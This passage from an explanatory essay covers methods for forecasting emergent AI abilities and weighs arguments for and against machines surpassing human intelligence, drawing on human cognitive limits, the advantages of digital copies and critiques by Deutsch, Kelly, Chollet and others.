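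Zhang and colleagues then fitted the line to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, including tests of broad knowledge and graduate-level science, the share of newer models above the line was within two percentage points of the expected share. On mathematics the line kept rising, so newer models did better than older ones with the same pre-training compute. A forecast based on compute would therefore have been too low in mathematics, one of the subjects where developers have concentrated their post-training. The comparison covered only models within the same range of compute, so the stable results show that the line held from one period to the next, but not that it would hold for larger models.

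### Training small models on the task

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to predict a large model's ability at a task from smaller models that do no better than chance. They fine-tuned the smaller models, which means training them further on examples of the task. A model that fails a task when it sees a few examples in its prompt may do better than chance after fine-tuning on several hundred. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models can succeed.

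They described each task with a line that stays flat and then rises. For a model with pre-training loss L, fine-tuned on n examples,

score = b + a · max(T(n) − L, 0)

where b is the score from guessing, a is the slope of the rise, and T(n) is the loss at which the ability appears. They found that this threshold moves with the number of examples as

T(n) = k · (log n)^γ + T₀

where k, γ and T₀ are constants. The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, fitted the curve, and followed it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The value of T there is their forecast of where the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

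The test used OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. Only saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model went into the fit, and none of them had clearly acquired the abilities. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters then showed where each ability really appeared. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. To find out how early they could have made a forecast, the researchers repeated the fit with fewer and weaker copies:

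| Task | Compute of the first successful model, relative to the strongest model in the earliest accurate forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| School-level mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

Counting any forecast error below 0.1 as a success was generous, because a model trained with 10²² operations needs roughly eight times as much compute to lower its loss by 0.1, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted formula. That formula describes models trained on different data, and many of the forecasts had errors much smaller than 0.1, but the lead times in the table are still rough.

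The researchers also applied the method to a harder set of programming problems, APPS, of which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 per cent. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Llama 2 has no larger version, so they could not check the prediction.

Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change that more pre-training would eventually cause, or it might bring out an ability the model had already learned but did not use. In the second case, the forecast would also be a warning about the present model, because anyone with a few hundred examples could bring out the ability.

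### An ability that no model has yet

When every existing model fails a task completely, forecasters can still extend the loss curve, but they have no scores from which to work out how loss relates to performance on the task. A shared capability scale has the same problem. If the best model has a capability of 2.6 and scores 1 per cent on a new benchmark, the formula of Ho and colleagues fits equally well with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 4.9, or a slope of 10 and a difficulty of 3.06. For a future model with a capability of 3.2, the first pair predicts a score of 3 per cent and the second predicts 80 per cent. Ho and colleagues suspect that their estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high because few models have done well on them.

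Making more attempts helps if a computer can check the answers. A single success in 100,000 attempts would give the forecaster a pass rate to extrapolate from. But if 10,000 attempts all fail, the true rate is probably below 0.03 per cent, and it could be one in 5,000, one in a billion or zero. These rates would lead to very different forecasts for the next model.

Fine-tuning is better supported as a prediction method, because Snell and colleagues designed and tested it for models that still perform at chance. It requires example solutions and a model that begins to succeed after training on them. It also provides a lead of only two to four times the compute, so a developer who increased compute tenfold in one step would pass the threshold where the ability emerges before the method could give any warning.

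Measurements on expert solutions could extend predictions to harder tasks, because Patel and colleagues' method and the hints that van Adrichem and colleagues gave to small models both detect differences among models that would all fail without help. It is still unclear how closely a model must follow an expert before it can succeed alone. Patel and colleagues' rankings carried over to benchmarks they hadn't used in choosing their measures, so a relation between closeness and success learned on tasks that models can already do might apply to a new task. But they showed this only for the order of models, which is easier to predict than the point at which a model first succeeds.

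Forecasting an ability beyond that of the best people is harder still, because no expert can write the solution. Forecasters can still extend a trend past the best people where performance has a continuous scale, as in the earlier chess example. They can also count rare successes in domains where a computer can recognise a correct answer that nobody has found. This is possible in mathematics with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step.

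Researchers could also test the other methods in hindsight. They could take a proof first found by a large model and give parts of it to older, smaller models whose training ended before the proof appeared. If these models followed the proof better with increasing size, even at sizes far too small to produce it, similar measurements might have given some warning. If there was no improvement until the model that found the proof, the measurements would have given no warning, even to a forecaster who already knew the solution.

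## The limits of human cognition and which of them machines share

The usual case for headroom above the best people starts from biology:

1. Particular biological facts, such as the size of the skull, limit human thought.
2. These facts do not limit thinking as such.
3. A system without them could therefore think better than people do.

Measurements support the first two statements well. The third also depends on the assumption that the limits only hold people back. Typing twice as fast would not make a novelist's books twice as good, and some limits might even force people to think in useful ways.

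In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) groups the limits of human cognition into limits on time, computation and communication. He argues that much of what we recognise as intelligence is a way of coping with these limits. His examples include learning quickly, breaking a problem into parts and building on other people's knowledge.

### A lifetime of experience

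Griffiths estimates that one person can have significantly less than a million hours of experience. A million hours is 114 years, and someone who listened to speech at 150 words per minute for that long would hear 9 billion words. GPT-3's training text contained more than 400 billion tokens, which he compares to a person talking nonstop for over 5,000 years.

People cope by learning from very few examples, as they must to recognise dangers such as tigers in time to survive. The comparison with GPT-3 is a little unfair to machines, because evolution did some of the learning in advance, much as pre-training does for a network. But evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) calculate that this is at most 6 billion bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes. That limit is generous, because it assumes that every letter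 of the genome independently shapes the brain.

### One brain's worth of computation

Working memory is what a person can hold in mind and use at one moment. The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that it holds about seven items. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) argued that Miller had meant this as a rough estimate, and that the real limit averages about four "chunks" when experimenters prevent people from rehearsing or grouping the material. A chunk is a group that someone already knows as a unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks. It also reports that people recall about eight digits or six concrete words, but only one or two shaded cubes. Researchers still disagree about what to count, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains, but all the proposed limits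 are far below the several books that a language model can take in within seconds. However, taking in a book is easier than using all of it at once, and Genewein and colleagues list very long texts among the things current models handle poorly.

People also act on information slowly. Zheng and Meister estimate the rate at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is 10 bits per second. A pack of 52 cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and a champion who memorised a shuffled pack in 12.74 seconds therefore took in 226 bits at 17.7 bits per second. Their other figures include:

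| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (world record) | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, but the brain discards nearly everything it receives. A person who absorbed 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

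These rates cover only information that makes a difference to a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder does not. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control people need for walking, though he accepted it for conscious tasks. A bigger difficulty for the headroom argument is that the rate does not measure the quality of the thinking. A mathematician who thinks for a year and then writes a one-page proof has produced about a ten-thousandth of a bit per second, while a cheap device that prints random numbers produces bits millions of times faster.

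People can also follow only one train of thought at a time, and this limit matters more for difficult problems. According to Zheng and Meister, even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all in parallel would have a great advantage. A computer with enough processors can do this.

The brain's signals are also slow. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres per second, and neurons in the cortex typically fire only a few times a second. Signals in a computer travel at around 10⁸ metres per second, according to *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020). The brain has billions of neurons working at once, so signals that travel a million times faster don't make a computer a million times better at thinking. But signal speed affects how large a thinking system can grow before its parts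 communicate too slowly to work together. In the 1.5 milliseconds that the fastest nerve signal needs to cross a 15-centimetre brain, an electronic signal could travel 150 kilometres.

A larger brain would also need more food. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), the brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses 20 per cent of the body's energy, and in infants the share is close to half. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011) estimates that a neuron uses about the same amount of energy in different species, so a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. The 16 billion neurons of the human cortex use about 250 kilocalories a day. A cortex with 100 billion would use about 1,560, which is most of what an adult eats. It would also have to fit in the skull. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*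 puts the average skull's capacity at about 1,700 cubic centimetres, of which brain cells already fill about 1,350.

In both brains and machines, moving information takes much more energy than computing with it. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that the human cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for sending signals over long distances. For chips, *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a 2026 study of energy use in neural networks, cites figures of about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 65,000 times as much. A company can put up a bigger building and buy more electricity for its machines, but nobody can do the equivalent for a brain.

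### Getting thoughts from one head to another

People can't copy what they know into someone else's brain. Griffiths regards language, teaching, writing and scientific journals as ways around this limit, because they let a group solve problems that are too hard for one person or would take longer than a lifetime. They work well enough that one person's working memory and lifespan are poor measures of what humanity can do, so a fair comparison has to be between machines and people with notebooks, libraries and computers.

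All these aids still pass through a narrow channel. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2017) compared humans and computers in *Living Together* by their "embodiment factor":

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

He took the brain to perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second and rounded the fastest human communication to 100 bits per second, which gives a factor of 10¹⁶. A desktop computer of the time could perform about 10¹⁰ operations and exchange about 10⁹ bits per second, which gives a factor of 10. The estimate for the brain could be wrong by several orders of magnitude without changing the comparison much. On this account, a person can communicate only a minute fraction of what their brain computes, whereas a computer can communicate a good part of it.

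Connecting brains directly to computers may not speed up communication much. Elon Musk has promoted implants from his company Neuralink as a way around the slowness of typing. Zheng and Meister predict that a healthy user would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, because the fingers already keep pace with thought, and that a telephone would work as well as an implant.

### What computing power can and cannot buy

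Digital systems have six advantages that grow as computers improve, according to Genewein and colleagues. They can take in and send out information faster, process it faster, and hold more of it in memory. They can move from one computer to another. Operators can copy them perfectly, including everything they have learned, and can pause a copy or restore it later. The copies can also share experience directly. Identical networks, for example, can average the changes that training would make to each one's parameters, so that every network learns from the experience of all.

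Machines can copy and share data, which weakens all three of Griffiths's limits: time, computation and communication. He suggests that being destroyed might not be a bad outcome for an intelligent system that had already transferred its data to another instance. For people, the limits make one another worse, because a short life leaves less time to compute and poor communication makes it harder to use what others have computed.

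Genewein and colleagues also list limits that would apply to any thinker, however much computing it had. The examples on the right are illustrations.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light, and erasing information takes energy. |
| Real time | A five-year drug trial takes five years unless somebody can simulate the patients accurately enough. |
| Handling matter | Building a chip factory takes time, energy and materials. |
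| Ignorance | Small errors in measuring today's weather spoil the forecast for next month. |
| Complexity | Some problems need so many steps that faster computers hardly help. |
| Logic | No program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. |

Chips and brains both use far more energy than physics requires. At room temperature, the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit (the Landauer limit) is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Adding two 32-bit numbers and keeping only the sum erases about 32 bits, which could in principle take as little as 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The chip in the earlier example uses about 200,000 times that for the addition, and nearly all of its energy goes to fetching the numbers. The study of cortical energy use found that neurons fall short of the best possible efficiency by a factor of about 10⁸.

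Complexity is a tighter limit for some tasks. Suppose the best method for a planning problem has to try 2ⁿ combinations to arrange n items. A computer ten million times as powerful could handle only 23 more items in the same time, because 2²³ is about 8 million. Genewein and colleagues add that such bounds often describe the worst case, and that in practice good approximate answers can take far less computation. A machine might therefore do much better than a person on problems that neither could solve exactly.

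The limits in the table rule out an all-knowing machine, but they are little help in estimating how capable a machine could become. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could prevent ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

### A million copies at ten times the speed

The simplest way to turn digital advantages into superhuman performance is to make a million copies of a system of about human ability and run each at ten times human speed. In one year, the group would do ten million years' worth of human thinking. If a person takes an hour to read a scientific paper, the group could read 100 million papers in ten hours. Each copy would have read only 100 of them, so the copies would then have to share what they had learned. They could exchange complete notes or combine their training, whereas people would have to rely on summaries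 and conversations.

How much faster the group could finish a project depends on how the work divides. Let S be the years of thinking that one person would have to do in sequence, because each step depends on the last. Let P be the years of thinking that any number of people could share out, and R the years spent waiting for experiments or construction. If sharing out the work costs nothing, the group needs

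T = S/10 + P/10,000,000 + R

One person could never finish a project with S = 10, P = 10,000 and R = 2. Ten thousand people would need 10 + 1 + 2 = 13 years. The million copies would need 1 + 0.001 + 2, or about three years, two of them spent waiting. Making every copy ten times faster again would cut the total only to 2.1 years, and doubling the number of copies would save a few hours. In pure mathematics R is close to zero, so the copies would have a far greater advantage there than in medicine.

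Copies also make it easier to expand a field. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. An operator could run 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours if it had enough computers, or within weeks if it had to install more first.

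The weakness of a group of copies is that its members are alike. Suppose that 101 voters each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if they are copies that all make the same mistakes, it will be right only 60 per cent of the time, however many vote. Giving the copies different instructions or adding some randomness to their reasoning would make their errors less alike. Genewein and colleagues attribute the success of human organisations to specialisation as well as to numbers. Copies could also specialise by training on different material, but they would then no longer be interchangeable.

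Many copies of a median person also might not match one exceptional person. They could do work that divides into parts and has results that are easy to check, such as searching millions of lines of software for faults. But they might still miss an idea that no median person would have in ten thousand years. This matters less in practice than it seems, because the system's owners could choose which version to copy, such as one that turned out to be an outstanding chemist.

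The last constraint is power, and estimates of how much machines would need differ enormously. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, a 2023 paper, argues that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future because its computations would need more energy than civilisation can supply. It contrasts the brain's 12 watts with the 21 million watts of Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, which performed 1.685 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A million copies running at ten times human speed would have to do the work of ten million brains. If matching one brain takes 10¹⁸ operations per second, as Lawrence assumed, hardware like Frontier's would draw about 125 terawatts, roughly six times all the energy humanity uses. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* quotes estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶. At 10¹³, the copies would need 1.25 gigawatts, the output of one large power station.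 Newer chips perform more operations per watt, and a machine might match human work with fewer operations than a brain uses. Energy could therefore limit the number of copies, but it isn't a good reason to expect none.

### Whether the limits help people think

Griffiths and Lawrence both give reasons to doubt that a mind without human limits would be a human mind with extra powers. Griffiths argues that a system with enough computation could plan all the way to its final goal without the subgoals people use. A person solving a Rubik's cube, for example, might complete one face first and then work on the rest, using a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences of moves. A booklet can explain this method, and the fastest solvers need around 50 moves. Researchers have used computers to show that 20 are always enough, but those short solutions have little structure for a person to learn.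 Griffiths also cites Go experts who found AI programs' moves alien because they could not tell what each move was for.

Lawrence's version concerns communication. Because people can share so little of what they think, each of them has to keep a detailed private model of the world and of other people, which lets a few words or gestures convey a great deal. In a scene that a screenwriter suggested to him, a man comes home to find his partner sitting in silence and goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she realises that he knows about her mother. The sound carries hardly any information in the engineer's sense, and its meaning depends on what they already know about each other. In later work, which Genewein and colleagues summarise, Lawrence argued that machines with plenty of bandwidth may not need such coarse,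 abstract models and so may never develop the capacity to form them.

Some experiments suggest that a limit can help a learner. According to *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman showed that networks learned grammatical rules better if they started with short, simple sequences. One proposed explanation is that a short memory forces the learner to break language into chunks it can store and reuse. Thamma and Heilbron tested this in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), using transformers, which normally keep a perfect record of the text in front of them. When they made the networks' memory of earlier words fade, the networks learned language better. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) reports that Mita and colleagues (2025) also improved a transformer's grammar by restricting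 how far back it could look and gradually relaxing the restriction during training.

These networks learned from roughly as much language as a child might hear. A memory limit would be expected to help most at this scale, because a learner with little data has to rely on built-in preferences. The results don't show that a network trained on trillions of words would benefit. The evidence is mixed even at the smaller scale. Thamma and Heilbron note that there was no consistent benefit in studies that made the training material gradually harder without limiting memory.

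The better reply to Griffiths and Lawrence is that engineers can build a human limit into a network temporarily. If a fading memory helps a network learn grammar, they can train it with one and remove it afterwards, as Mita and colleagues did in part. A person, by contrast, must use the same working memory to learn to talk and to check a long proof.

Machines also have bottlenecks that can force them to find general rules. Chinchilla trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, far too much text to store word for word. In the grokking experiments, small networks switched from memorised answers to a general method when weight decay penalised large parameters. These networks were under pressure to compress even though they did not have human limits on memory or rate of speech.

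Nor can machines do without shortcuts such as subgoals altogether. Griffiths describes the choice of how to think as a trade-off, in which a thinker picks the computation c that maximises

expected benefit of c − cost of c

More computing power makes it worthwhile to look further ahead before acting. But on problems where the number of possibilities doubles with every extra item, looking ahead soon takes too much computation again. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about search, which fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, unless something narrows down the possibilities. Planning straight to the goal works for a Rubik's cube because the puzzle is small and its rules are exact. A machine managing a company would still have to simplify, though perhaps in ways that people would find hard to follow.

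Griffiths concludes only that intelligence without human limits would have a different "flavor", and he allows that it might be superhuman. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes measuring how competent a system is separately from how close its constraints are to human ones. A machine could score high on the first measure and low on the second. The objection from Griffiths and Lawrence is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that machines will resemble faster people than to doubt that they will get better results. The objection would be stronger if some valuable kind of thinking needed a bottleneck that engineers could not reproduce, but neither Griffiths nor Lawrence has identified one.

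### People as a recent product of evolution

Supporters of the headroom premise often add an argument from evolution. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals to leave descendants, and intelligence beyond that uses food without bringing any advantage. *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000 years, and built a technological civilisation almost as soon as it was able to. Bostrom concluded in *Superintelligence* that people are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have done so. If so, they are unlikely to also be close to the upper limit of intelligence.

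Zheng and Meister's account of human slowness fits this argument. They suggest that 10 bits per second was enough for our ancestors because the dangers and opportunities around them changed slowly, just as a snail's much slower pace is enough until it has to cross a road. They trace the single train of thought to the first nervous systems, which steered animals towards food by smell. An animal can take only one path at a time, so it had no use for a brain that could follow several at once. Human thought may have inherited this design. Memory champions, for example, remember long lists by imagining a walk through a familiar place and leaving an item at each stop. Zheng and Meister admit that this history does not explain how the brain's circuits limit us to one train of thought.

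*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) considers the possibility that a "village idiot" and Einstein, whom people tend to place at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, might be almost indistinguishable on a scale that covered all possible minds. A steadily improving machine could then seem stupid for years before passing from the village idiot's level to Einstein's in about a month. This is a useful warning about human judgement, but it assumes that the scale continues far above Einstein, which is the point in dispute.

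At most, the evolutionary argument removes a reason for expecting human intelligence in general to be at a ceiling, since the pressures that shaped it were food, time and survival. It doesn't show how much room there is above human intelligence. Evolution sometimes comes very close to a physical limit. The rod cells of the human eye, for example, can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. Some mental abilities might also be near a ceiling, as an adult's play at noughts and crosses is.

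It also doesn't show whether anyone can build something better. Zheng and Meister think it is clear that machines will excel at any task people now do, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". But extra computing power helps only if a method exists that can use it. Researchers had such a method for chess decades before they had one for conversation, although both kinds of program could run on the same computers.

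## Arguments that machines cannot go far beyond people

Some critics think machines could never go far beyond people, even with no biological limits and as much computing power as anyone could buy. Others think that "smarter than human" has no clear meaning, or that such machines are possible in principle but nobody could build them by training on data.

### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can already understand everything that any mind could understand. In outline, his argument is:

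1. People create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising them, and this method can reach anything that has an explanation.
2. A mind that understood something people cannot would need either more speed and memory or a different kind of understanding.
3. People can make up for limited speed and memory with pencil, paper and computers.
4. Anyone who believes that some things are open only to a different kind of understanding is really denying that the world is explicable, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural.

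If all this is right, machines can surpass people only in speed and memory.

The online post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that explanation has a threshold, as computation does. Once a computer has a small set of basic operations, it can run any program, given enough time and memory, and adding more operations won't let it compute anything new. He thinks people have crossed a similar threshold for explanations and chimpanzees have not.

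The philosopher Colin McGinn had taken the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to an understanding of it. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. Human minds are also products of biology, so McGinn expects them to be closed to some things too. His main candidate is whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He argues that people know consciousness only through introspection and brains only through the senses, and that neither leads to the link between the two. McGinn considers the link entirely natural, and thinks a different kind of mind might find it easy to understand.

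Neither of them proves his case. People have not yet explained consciousness, but that could mean that they never will or that the problem is hard. Deutsch's threshold for computation is a mathematical result about machines with unlimited memory, and nobody has proved a similar result for explanation. A reply in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* uses the example of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. The writer could probably compute the value for 5 and 5 with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but doubts that this would amount to understanding it.

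Even if Deutsch is right, speed and memory alone can make an enormous difference. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 140 billion operations. A person doing one operation every ten seconds with a pencil, without sleeping, would take about 44,000 years to produce one token. Kevin Kelly (2017) argues more generally in *The AI Cargo Cult* that all forms of thinking are equivalent only "if you ignore time".

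A person with a computer could run Chinchilla in seconds, but the computer would be doing the work. The person still has to follow an explanation to understand it, and nobody lives long enough to hear more than about 9 billion words. Deutsch's argument does not rule out longer explanations. A large group could divide one up, but no member would understand the whole. A review of the book on the website Fourmilab counts "our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among the tools with which people might eventually explain everything. If a superhuman machine counts as one of humanity's tools, humanity can explain whatever the machine can, but this no longer limits the machine.

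Deutsch's conclusion is therefore compatible with Bostrom's speed superintelligence, a mind like a human's but much faster. His conclusion would rule out only a machine whose explanations people could not follow however much time and help they had.

### Whether intelligence is a quantity

Kelly, a technology writer, objects to the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with machines moving past people. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is much worse than a person at other things. Kelly concludes that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

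He adds that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He expects AI to exceed people in many dimensions, but doesn't expect any single system to do everything better. He observes that machines as a group have long outdone people physically, yet no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does.

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, makes a narrower objection, which he thinks holds whatever intelligence turns out to be. He relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts can be both ordered and added. Lengths can be, since two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as one two-metre rod. Nobody has shown that amounts of intelligence can be added in this way. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to a reference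 group, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. The step from topaz to corundum on that scale is roughly a doubling in hardness, while the next step, from corundum to diamond, is roughly a fourfold increase.

This is a good objection to Altman's statement that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it. A logarithmic law needs a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts. But the claim that a machine is smarter than a person requires only a ranking. The Mohs scale doesn't measure amounts of hardness, yet it correctly ranks diamond above topaz.

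Kelly's objection is harder to answer because separate abilities may not produce a single ranking of minds. Suppose a machine scores 90 on one task and 40 on another, while a person scores 60 and 70. The machine has the higher average only if the first task counts for more than half of the total. Against this, Brock mentions the psychologist Charles Spearman, who reported in 1904 that children who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. Ruan and colleagues found that language models' benchmark scores also rise and fall together. These correlations make a single number a useful summary, but they don't show that abilities have to rise together, so a new kind of machine might break the pattern.

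#### The Legg–Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to solve this problem by averaging over every computable task. In their score, each environment (a task and the world where the agent performs it) has a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a task with a 30-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 40-bit program.

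No computer can calculate the score exactly, because it covers infinitely many environments and no program can find K for all of them. Doing so would require knowing which programs eventually stop. Genewein and colleagues describe the ideal agent, AIXI, which by definition gets the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI either, although increasingly powerful systems could come closer to it.

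The score also depends on a reference machine, which is essentially the programming language used to measure the length of programs. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, c, however complicated the environment. But this can change a task's weight by a factor of up to 2^c, and c can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would count for a great deal. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any fixed program, even one that always takes the same action, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Researchers can avoid such results by choosing a natural reference machine, but the formula doesn't define which ones are natural.

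According to the "no free lunch" theorem, as described in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), all learning methods have the same expected error if every possible task counts equally. Suppose a learner has seen the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and must predict the next digit. If all continuations are equally likely, every method will be right half the time, including one that always expects the pattern to break. A learner, human or machine, does better than chance only if it suits the tasks it meets, so no one can measure "general" learning without first choosing a range of tasks.

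#### Better at every task people care about

A simpler reply to Kelly is to compare results one task at a time, on the tasks that people care about. A machine that scored 90 and 75 on the two tasks above would beat the person's 60 and 70 however the tasks were weighted, so nobody would need to combine them into a single quantity. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence this way, as superhuman results on virtually all tasks of human interest.

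Kelly's trade-offs could still prevent any single machine from achieving this, but they constrain software less than physical machines. A racing car cannot also be a crane, but a single computer system can contain a chess program, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and a language model that decides which of them to use. The system has to recognise each task correctly and needs enough memory for all its parts, but its owners can add memory. Trade-offs are severe when resources are fixed, as they are for a brain that has to fit inside a skull.

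The word "virtually" is somewhat vague. Genewein and colleagues expect that progress may be "jagged", with machines far above people on some tasks and below them on others. People could then disagree for years about whether a machine that was better at 99 tasks out of 100 was superhuman, because they disagreed about how many exceptions to allow. Each of the 99 comparisons would still have a clear meaning.

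### A better brain in the same world

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, used the no free lunch theorem for another purpose in an essay from November 2017, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He was criticising the idea that a machine slightly smarter than its makers would design a still smarter one, and so on until machines left people far behind. His argument has three main premises:

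1. Intelligence is specialised. A mind can handle the problems of its own body and surroundings, and no mind can handle all problems.
2. Surroundings limit what a mind can achieve, however good the brain.
3. Most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and the rest of civilisation.

Chollet concludes that a better brain in the same world would gain little. He suggests that a newly formed human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days. He also points out that very high IQs rarely lead to great discoveries, and the physicist Richard Feynman reportedly scored only 126. No person has yet designed a mind smarter than their own, and Chollet expects improvement to come from civilisation as a whole.

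Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, replied in December 2017 that the no free lunch theorem is irrelevant. The theorem averages over all possible worlds, most of which have no order, but the real world follows regular laws that a mind can learn and reuse. For example, people have reached the Moon using brains that evolved among hunter-gatherers.

The point about IQ is weaker than it looks, because so few people have extremely high scores. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 44 scores at least 130, but only about one in 650,000 scores at least 170. Even if each person in the higher group were a hundred times as likely to make a great discovery as a person who scored between 130 and 170, the lower group would still make more than 99 per cent of the two groups' great discoveries. A list of famous scientists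 with moderately high scores is therefore little evidence of what extra intelligence can do, and no evidence about minds outside the human range.

Chollet is right that ability depends on both a brain and its surroundings, but how much a better brain gains depends on how the two combine. Let B stand for the quality of the brain and E for that of its surroundings. If

achievement = min(B, E)

then the worse of the two sets the limit, and improving B achieves nothing once B exceeds E. If instead

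achievement = B × E

then doubling B doubles the achievement, even if the surroundings stay the same. Experimenters have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and the chimpanzees did not learn to speak. For them, the brain was the limit. In particle physics the limit is often the equipment. Kelly argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He may exaggerate, since better physicists could get more out of old data, but they would still eventually need new experiments.

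A machine also doesn't have to start in a poor environment, since it can use the same libraries and software as people, and many copies can build up shared knowledge much faster than people can. In chess, AlphaZero produced its own training environment by playing against itself. This works where a computer can supply both the problems and a reliable judgement of the results, as in games and much of mathematics. It works less well in medicine, where the answer may depend on a five-year trial. Chollet's argument is thus a good reason to expect uneven progress, with slower gains where learning depends on the physical world, but not to expect small gains everywhere.

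### A proof that machines cannot learn to be like people

A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claim to have proved mathematically that building a machine with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning the work required grows too fast to be feasible (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). They reach this conclusion even though they accept that human thought may be a form of computation.

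They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has samples of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation s, written as a string of up to n zeros and ones, with something a person might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

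The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must exceed that chance. This margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If a person might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, a random choice will look human 1 per cent of the time, and a program that managed 1.1 per cent might be good enough.

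Van Rooij and colleagues also make Ingenia's job easier in other ways. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. She needs only a non-negligible chance of finding one. Their theorem is that no method can do this in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

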